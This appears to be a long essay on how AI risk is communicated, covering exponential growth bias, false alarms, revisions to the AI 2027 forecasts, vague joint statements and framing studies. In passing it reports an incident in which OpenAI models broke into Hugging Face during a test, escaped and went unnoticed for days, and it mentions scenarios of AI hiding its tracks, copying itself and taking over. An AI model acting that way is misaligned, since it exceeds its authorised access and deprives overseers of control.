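| Hours, if the length doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
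| Hours, if it gains one each time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

After a year the true figure is twice the guess. After two years it is nine times the guess.

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of growing numbers. Two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found this tendency to underestimate in highly educated people, even those who knew about it.

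The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a reason to try again to explain exponential growth. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to assume cases rose by the same number each day. Telling people to avoid this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele instead changed how they framed the question. Most participants badly underestimated how many infections a precaution would prevent, but they did better when given a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate. When the researchers asked how much time the precaution would gain, the typical answer was correct.

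This suggests talking about AI in terms of time. People may grasp "from an hour's work to a full working week in under two years" more easily than "64-fold", though an experiment about infections can't establish that.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that exponential growth bias makes *AI 2027* less persuasive, because readers with no feel for exponential growth find the story unrealistic and dismiss it. This is plausible, but their message test compared themes such as jobs and extinction, so it doesn't show how much of the scepticism comes from the bias.

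Some of this doubt may have better grounds. Even people who calculate exponential growth correctly need the right doubling time, and estimates of it change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's estimate had fallen from 5.5 months to 4, which raises growth over two years from about 21-fold to 64-fold. Growth can also slow, as it did with the virus whenever enough people stayed at home, so a listener who doubts the 64-fold figure may simply expect the doubling to stop.

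### When a false alarm is worth it

Weather researchers use a simple rule to decide when a precaution is worthwhile. If a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L from an event with probability p, acting always costs C, while waiting costs L only if the event occurs, or p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which means p is greater than C ÷ L.

If a precaution costs $1 and would avert a loss of $20, it is worth taking when the risk of that loss is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Suppose the risk is 10%. Over ten such warnings, someone who always acts pays $10, while someone who never acts loses about $20. Acting is clearly right, but about nine of the ten warnings will prove false, so anyone who only counts how often the forecaster was wrong will conclude that acting was a mistake.

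The rule needs care when applied to AI. L includes only the loss the precaution would prevent, so if the threshold is 5% for a precaution that always works, it is 10% for one that works half the time. And if the loss is human extinction, a speaker can make L so large that the rule seems to justify any precaution against any risk, however far-fetched. It is then more useful to argue about whether any evidence supports the probability and whether the precaution would help.

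In an early case, OpenAI announced its text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In headlines, journalists had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

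OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months over concerns about misuse, and presented the delay partly as an experiment in how to release models responsibly. People still cite the episode as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI had to decide before it could know how people would use the model. The delay itself did fairly little harm, but the episode may have done more harm later if it made people less willing to believe the next warning.

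### Whether false alarms erode trust

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, measured that kind of harm in a laboratory. Students played managers deciding whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised most of the students, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salt. Some students also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students.

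| Aid advised salt at a frost risk of | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Trust, advice only (1–6) | Trust, advice and probability (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was generally lower when the aid gave more false alarms, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. But fewer false alarms also meant more missed freezes. At the 40% setting, the advice had no measurable influence on what students did, even though they rated it about as trustworthy as students at the other settings did.

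Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to trust, decisions or how closely students followed the advice. Showing the probability of frost worked better. At the 20% setting, it improved both decisions and compliance, and probably raised trust a little. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the same main result in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

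*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a different game, in which players chose between paying for protection and risking a loss. Recommendations to buy protection that came without a probability became less effective after false alarms, because the forecast had sounded certain. Probabilities worked better after false alarms, and a forecast with both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

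Low probabilities can backfire, though. In earlier road-salting experiments, LeClerc found that students who saw a frost risk of roughly 17% to 23% salted less than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. They probably took 20% to mean "it won't happen", and people could easily take a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe the same way. LeClerc discusses comparing a risk with its usual level, as doctors do when they say smokers are almost six times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. But AI catastrophes have no usual level, and such comparisons can make people overcautious.

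These experiments are limited evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. Even LeClerc's most reliable aid was wrong more than half the time it advised salt, so the results don't show how people treat a source that is usually right. The students had only a small cash prize at stake and could see the next temperature at once. People who hear a warning about AI may wait years to learn whether it was justified, and a precaution that works makes the warning look like a false alarm.

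Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. According to Mileti and Sorensen, about 70% of hurricane evacuation warnings were false alarms, yet people tolerated them. They consider the "cry wolf" effect a myth, provided that officials explain why the expected harm didn't occur. However, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, though openness can reduce scepticism. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor of the town of Carnation drives to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounds and finds that nobody else is coming.

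The difference could be partly due to whether people can see why a warning was given. They can follow a hurricane on television and see that it was real before it turned away, but when a siren sounds for no visible reason, they learn only that the siren is unreliable.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a year in its title. In the story, AI takes over coding and AI research during 2027 and quickly makes itself superintelligent. In one ending, it then kills everyone. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By its writers' count, almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

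The writers thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, but they never said they were confident about it. The most likely year is different from the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 5%, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the even-chance dates of Kokotajlo and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the change in April 2026:

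| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's even-chance date | Lifland's even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

The January revision was widely reported. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". A Romanian version of the story, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, included Gary Marcus's verdict that the scenario was a work of fiction.

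The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had exaggerated the change in its forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, the date by which the odds reach 50%. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years. The complaint was fair, but the group had put 2027 in the title and admitted that it hadn't displayed the relevant figures prominently.

The pace of progress in the AI 2027 scenario was too fast, but not absurdly so. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

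In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates closer again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. All the forecasters now expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than its human ones. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given acceleration on this scale less than a 4% chance.

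Press coverage shifted back with them. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Others thought people were overreacting. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's estimate is evidence about automating AI research, but little evidence about whether AI would then quickly surpass experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. This objection weakens the case for superintelligence by the end of 2027, but not the case for faster AI research.

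Someone who followed only the headlines would have heard that doom was coming in 2027, then that it wasn't, then that it was after all. But the forecasters' main advice hardly changed. They said that superintelligence might come soon, so people should be ready for that. This is the cost-loss rule in plain words, and it doesn't depend on whether the even-chance date is 2028 or 2030. The message "It might be soon, and getting ready takes years" would have stayed accurate through every revision, though it probably would not have drawn a million visitors.

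### A warning of "months"

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that the most advanced AI models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

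Two news reports differ on what intelligence agencies warned was months away. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* said it was the point when anyone could get hold of models with advanced hacking abilities. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) said it was the point when AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. A company could face attackers with these models without being overwhelmed if it used the intervening months to repair its systems.

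The agencies were much clearer about what to do. They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new, and CyberScoop notes that the guidance has been largely the same for decades. Familiar advice is easy to ignore, but these measures also protect against ordinary criminals, so much of the work is worth doing anyway. Even a modest chance that the agencies were right about AI would justify doing it sooner.

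Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This supported the claim that AI could already carry out serious attacks, though it happened during a test and involved no criminals. In August, AI companies published their own letter about cyber defence. By November, Mowshowitz noted another rise in cyber incidents (*AI #195*), although most came with assurances that they were not attacks. AI use had overloaded some systems, and hurried security updates had crashed others.

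If those assurances are correct, some of the disruption came from the faster updating that the agencies had asked for. That disruption counts against the rule, as does the staff time. It doesn't show that the June warning was false, because an update that crashes a system for an afternoon may also have fixed a flaw that an attacker would have used in the spring.

The agencies' warning was hard to check because they didn't name an event that would confirm it. They could have written, for example, that they expected people with little training to be able to break into out-of-date systems using freely downloadable AI by the end of the year. Both news outlets would have understood that the same way, and in January the agencies could have told the public whether it had happened and, if not, why.

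## Why public statements seem vague

The Five Eyes agencies named no event that would prove them right or wrong, which makes their warning vague in one sense. People also call warnings vague for several other reasons, and each problem needs a different fix. A sharper definition won't tell a hospital manager what to do next, for example, and a list of actions only helps readers who can understand the wording.

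### Five faults with one name

Some terms have no sharp boundary. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Neither "significantly" nor "essentially all" has an exact threshold. The institute's own press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. An AI that beat everyone at 60% of such tasks would fit the press release's description but not the statement's. Fixing this requires someone to set a threshold, such as a list of tests with a score for each. Any threshold will be a little arbitrary, but people can still follow it, as drivers do with speed limits.

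Other phrases have two meanings. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that society may need time "to address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, suspects that ordinary readers will think of models that break into other companies, as OpenAI's did that month. He thinks many signatories mean future AI that hides its tracks, copies itself and finally replaces humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes this criticism and agrees that the phrase is ambiguous. Naming one or both dangers would remove the ambiguity, though it might be harder to get people to sign that version.

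A claim can also be clear but too general to guide anyone. OpenAI's open letter of August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, includes the line "Make cyber defense an immediate leadership priority." Few chief executives would disagree, and few would do anything differently after reading it. The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* compares the letter with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required companies that sell connected products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The Next Web goes a bit far in calling this the letter's request turned into a legal duty, since reporting a flaw is different from fixing it, but the law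 does specify who must do what by when.

Jargon can also make specific advice sound vague. The same letter advises organisations that can't update a system to "apply and verify compensating controls". A security engineer knows this means protecting the system some other way, for example by cutting it off from the internet, and checking that the protection works. To most other people it sounds like filler. Some of the letter's most practical advice is therefore easy to dismiss, and needs plainer wording rather than more detail.

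Finally, a speaker may withhold details on purpose. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding details about the model's architecture, its training data and the computing power used. It gave both competition and safety as reasons, so readers couldn't tell how much each had mattered. If the safety reason is genuine, publishing the details would defeat the purpose of withholding them, but a speaker can still say what kind of detail is missing, why, and which outsiders have seen it.

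### What experts forget

Some of these faults are accidental. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in 1989.

The best-known demonstration is from a 1990 doctoral dissertation by Elizabeth Newton, a psychologist at Stanford University. Newton asked some people to tap the rhythm of a famous song on a table and others to name the song. The tappers, who heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs. The listeners heard only the taps and recognised 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

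A researcher who says "loss of control" may be thinking of years of experiments that the listener doesn't know about. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could add a public comment, and akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy, preserves 70 of them. One signatory warns about the risks of "RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. Many office workers know the abbreviation as repetitive strain injury. Another signatory mentions "CBRNE" without explaining that it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives.

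An anonymous Anthropic employee writes that many politicians and others outside the laboratories still suspect that claims about AI's abilities are marketing, while people inside argue over whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

Newton's task was unusually hard because tapping removes the melody, whereas a written sentence usually keeps some of its meaning. We therefore can't use the 2.5% to estimate how often AI warnings fail. The tappers' prediction of 50% is more useful because it shows how much people can overestimate their own clarity. To find out whether a text is clear, a writer has to try it on someone who doesn't already know what it means.

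### Why definitions may not be enough

Writers who notice their jargon usually add definitions. Hillary Shulman, Graham Dixon and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). They gave 650 adults short texts about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some people read about a robot's "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while others read that its movements were more precise and less shaky. Some of the people given jargon could see a term's definition by moving the mouse over it.

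People who read texts with jargon found them harder to process, reported less interest in science, and felt less able to take part in discussions about it. Defining the terms did little to help.

The researchers measured how easy the reading felt and how people rated themselves, so the definitions may still have taught some readers the terms. The texts also weren't warnings, which might hold people's attention better. Still, the result suggests replacing a term wherever plain words will do. For example, the cyber-defence letter could replace "least privilege" with "give each employee access only to what the job requires", which is longer but which readers don't have to look up.

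### Wording that many people can sign

Some vagueness is deliberate, and better writing won't remove it. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity isn't always the goal inside an organisation. Ambiguous language, which he called strategic ambiguity when used this way, can let people with different aims work together because each can read the shared text in their own way. A hospital's promise to "put patients first", for instance, will satisfy both the surgeon who wants a new operating theatre and the manager who would rather spend the money on nurses, while leaving the hospital free to choose between them later.

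The best-known AI statement is a one-sentence warning about extinction, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the sentence was short in order to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

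But people also sign precise texts they disagree with. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter, a request to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

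Almost none of the letter's signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The signatories signed anyway to give companies an excuse to be cautious, to push regulators or to get the public's attention. Vardi cared about present dangers, while another signatory, James Koppel, worried most about extinction.

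This was a student course paper, and it covers only signatories who chose to reply. It is still a good reason not to assume that everyone who signs a statement believes every sentence in it. It doesn't show that broad wording attracts more signatures, and Struckman and Kupiec instead credit the pause letter's concrete proposal with bringing people together.

Comparing who signed each document gives better evidence for Eisenberg's idea. The pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories, Roose notes, whereas the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement. But the statement would not have stopped any of their projects, so we can't tell whether they signed because its wording was broad or because it required little of them.

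Precise wording also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that critics have spent years using the pause letter to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted that particular pause.

### Four statements, read closely

The one-sentence statement, the call to ban superintelligence, "Pacing the Frontier" and the cyber-defence letter differ greatly in how much they leave unspecified.

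| Text | Who should act | What they should do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | Treat the risk as a global priority | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit development | Until two conditions hold |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | Support an international effort to develop tools | None |
| Cyber-defence letter, August 2026 | Every organisation, security companies, governments, AI companies | A long list of measures | "The coming months" |

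The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It assumes that the risk exists but doesn't say how large it is, how extinction would happen or what anyone should do.

The word "alongside" is easy to misread. It compares how much attention the risks deserve, so someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely could still sign the statement. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about how large the risk is.

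The sentence was specific enough for its stated purpose, though. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge, meaning that experts would know that other experts were worried, know that the others knew this too, and so on. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. An expert who thinks AI can't cause extinction would have no reason to sign, so a signature is evidence that the signatory thinks it could, but not of what they think should happen next.

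The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". As worded, these are minimum conditions, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

The signatories don't say what share of scientists makes a consensus or what would show that the public agrees. They also don't explain how a regulator could tell, before a company trains a system, that it will be superintelligent. The word "prohibition" caused some confusion too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

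The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Ball argued that enforcing it worldwide would take a global body with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice.

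Tegmark is right that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has defined its terms, but legislators restricting child labour eventually had to define them. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, an arbitrary line that an inspector could check. Nobody has drawn a comparable line for superintelligence that most experts accept, and the child labour example gives no reason to think drawing one will be easy.

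"Pacing the Frontier" is fairly definite about the danger. In it, the employees write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

They then ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow development, but the letter doesn't ask for a slowdown now. One such tool might let inspectors check what a rival country's data center is training. Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed this letter, saying that the world needs a plan for slowing down even if it never has to use it.

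Many people missed the distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which state lawmakers used "pace the frontier" in another sense, to mean that the laboratories themselves should work together until safety research caught up.

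The signatories didn't agree on the word either. In akrolsmir's copy of their comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, says slowing down means directing more research and development to safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta supports international cooperation to define pacing and wants "much more clarity" about it.

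Mowshowitz considers "pace" a very good choice because it let people sign without endorsing a pause. Soares calls "pace" a weasel word and would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz likes that version but thinks many of the signers would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

The compromise has a drawback that neither of them dwells on. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hopes that people in China, the United States and every laboratory will see that the others also want to slow down, which would make coordination possible. But signing the letter doesn't show that someone wants to slow down, since Hadfield signed it too. The letter shows that more than a thousand insiders want the option to slow down, which is useful to know but less than Klingner hopes for.

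More than 100 companies warned in an August 27 letter on cyber defence that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is the longest of the four texts and names the most measures, but it contains no deadlines for them and no sums of money. The signatories suggest judging progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, but they set no targets for these.

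They also contain no commitments. In this letter, the signatories call on "Frontier AI companies" to provide "significant funding", among other things. Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are frontier AI companies, so they are calling on themselves to pay without saying that they will. Some signatories may be doing this work anyway. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, for example, has committed to share what its strongest model finds with defenders. But a reader can't hold anyone to this letter. A sentence such as "By March, each AI company below will pay for security checks at 50 rural hospitals" would have been a commitment, but it would probably have been harder to get 100 companies to sign it.

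### Must a warning explain how the harm would happen?

Readers of the extinction statement often ask how AI would actually kill everyone. Roose noticed in 2023 that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause large-scale disruption. Some sceptics treat this as a reason to dismiss the danger altogether. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. We should believe that something will cause a disaster only if someone can describe how.
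2. Nobody can describe how AI would cause human extinction.
3. So we should not believe that it will.

The first premise has a sensible basis. If a warning describes how the harm would happen, other people can check the explanation and see where to put a safeguard. If warnings didn't have to do this, anyone could raise an alarm about anything.

However, the premise is too strict as a general rule, because a good record of results can justify a belief when the mechanism is missing. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had staff at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate among mothers fell from about 18% to about 2%. Germ theory came later, and many doctors rejected his advice, partly because he couldn't explain it well, when they should have looked at the death rates.

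The second premise is also partly wrong. Writers have published many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe, including *AI 2027*. But they rarely claim that events will follow their scenario, so a sceptic can reply that a collection of possible scenarios isn't an explanation.

People who worry about AI often explain this vagueness by comparing AI to a chess opponent. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compares controlling superhuman AI to playing chess against it: "You will just lose." A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without knowing a single move in advance. A beginner who could foresee all the grandmaster's moves would be playing at the grandmaster's level.

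Chess players can use Elo ratings to calculate how confident to be in the stronger player, without knowing how that player will win. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

But chess ratings come from the results of earlier games. Chess also has fixed rules, two players who both want to win, and equal forces at the start. Humanity has no record of contests with superintelligent AI, and people would start out in control of the power stations and the armies. We also don't know that such an AI would oppose us.

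Tontchev adds that with a rogue superintelligence, "the game won't be chess", and means this as a further reason for fear, since the AI could do things that no rule forbids and nobody has thought of. The point also helps the sceptic, because outside chess there are no ratings for predicting who will win.

The chess reply defeats the first premise, because chess is a clear case where we can know the outcome without knowing the steps. It also supports the claim that if an AI were far better than people at everything that matters in a conflict, and its aims conflicted with ours, our failure to think of its method would not be reassuring. The analogy provides no evidence that either condition holds. A sceptic can reasonably ask for that evidence, but can't infer "it won't happen" from "nobody can say how".

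A speaker can partly answer a sceptic by describing the known steps and admitting where they end. In the Hugging Face incident, the models escaped and went unnoticed for days, but they stopped when OpenAI shut them down. A lay listener can understand that account and ask what would have to change for the shutdown to fail.

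## Framing and the choice of which harm to put first

A campaigner who can explain loss of control clearly still has to decide whether to open with it, because a voter at the door may listen for only two minutes. The campaigner could start with a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, office jobs that AI may replace, or AI that nobody can switch off. Any of these could lead to the same request, such as a law requiring companies to test their models before release.

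Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize, which affects what the issue seems to be about. The law seems to be about protecting children if the campaigner opens with the chatbot, and about human survival if they open with the off switch.

### Same fact or different fact

Researchers use "framing" for two things. Equivalence framing means wording the same fact as a gain or as a loss. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble, against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, only 22% did, although the outcome was the same.

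*Increase framing in science communication linked to stronger public impact*, published in October 2025, describes a study in which participants received a $20 bonus and could donate to a non-profit. They gave more when a finding was presented as an increase in someone's chances of being hired than when the same finding was presented as a decrease.

Emphasis framing means choosing which harm or benefit to talk about, and most disputes about AI messages concern this choice. An advertisement about jobs and one about extinction give people different information, so people can reasonably respond to them differently.

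A single framing sentence does little to change support for developing AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found that 58% of Americans who read no framing sentence supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity" and 59% of those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems.

Reading a whole article has a larger effect. In May 2024, other researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The risk article made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and daily life more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article made them more positive by 0.40. The risk article had a much smaller effect on support for federal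 regulation, raising it by 0.21 points.

That article combined many harms, so nobody can tell from the results which of them had the effect. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which an advertiser can't do.

### The distraction claim

In 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, many critics argued that talk of existential risk distracts from present-day harms. An editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is plausible, because attention and money are limited. AI companies might also prefer a debate about hypothetical machines to one about biased software they already sell.

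Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance so they couldn't pick the most convenient analysis afterwards. Study 1 ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

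All participants except a control group, which read nothing, read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people, ratings of present-day harms should have fallen. This is how those ratings changed compared with the control group (a dash means that Hoes and Gilardi give no result):

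| Question about present-day harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi made 69 predictions, and three or four of those would pass that test by chance even if the headlines did nothing. They therefore also report adjusted P-values, which set a stricter standard, and only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 clearly meets it.

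The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly misses statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051), which does not prove there was no effect. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well find a biased hiring program less serious by comparison, but no less likely. However, Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate more statements, found a slight rise instead.

Reading about extinction from AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about present-day harms, and they still think AI is more capable of causing those harms than existential ones. The simple claim that extinction warnings distract people from present-day harms therefore looks wrong, though the warnings might make those harms seem a little less grave.

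The experiments can't show whether talking about existential risk affects funding or law. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years.

The evidence from policy and funding in 2023 is mixed on whether the extinction statement drew attention away from AI's present harms. In August the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its previous grant. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt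 with subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the statement.

The distraction argument also has a political version. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that money flowing to opposing camps has polarised the field. Hickok says that policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, and that this weakens the response to AI's effects on civil rights. This could be true even if no individual voter were distracted. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has since said that it was wrong about public opinion and that he doesn't think coalitions have suffered either.

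### When present-day harms push out catastrophe

Distraction can also work in the opposite direction. For groups that want the public to see how AI reproduces social bias, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in huge amounts of data, then adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. The institute's survey experiments included 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026), and it also ran interviews and group discussions.

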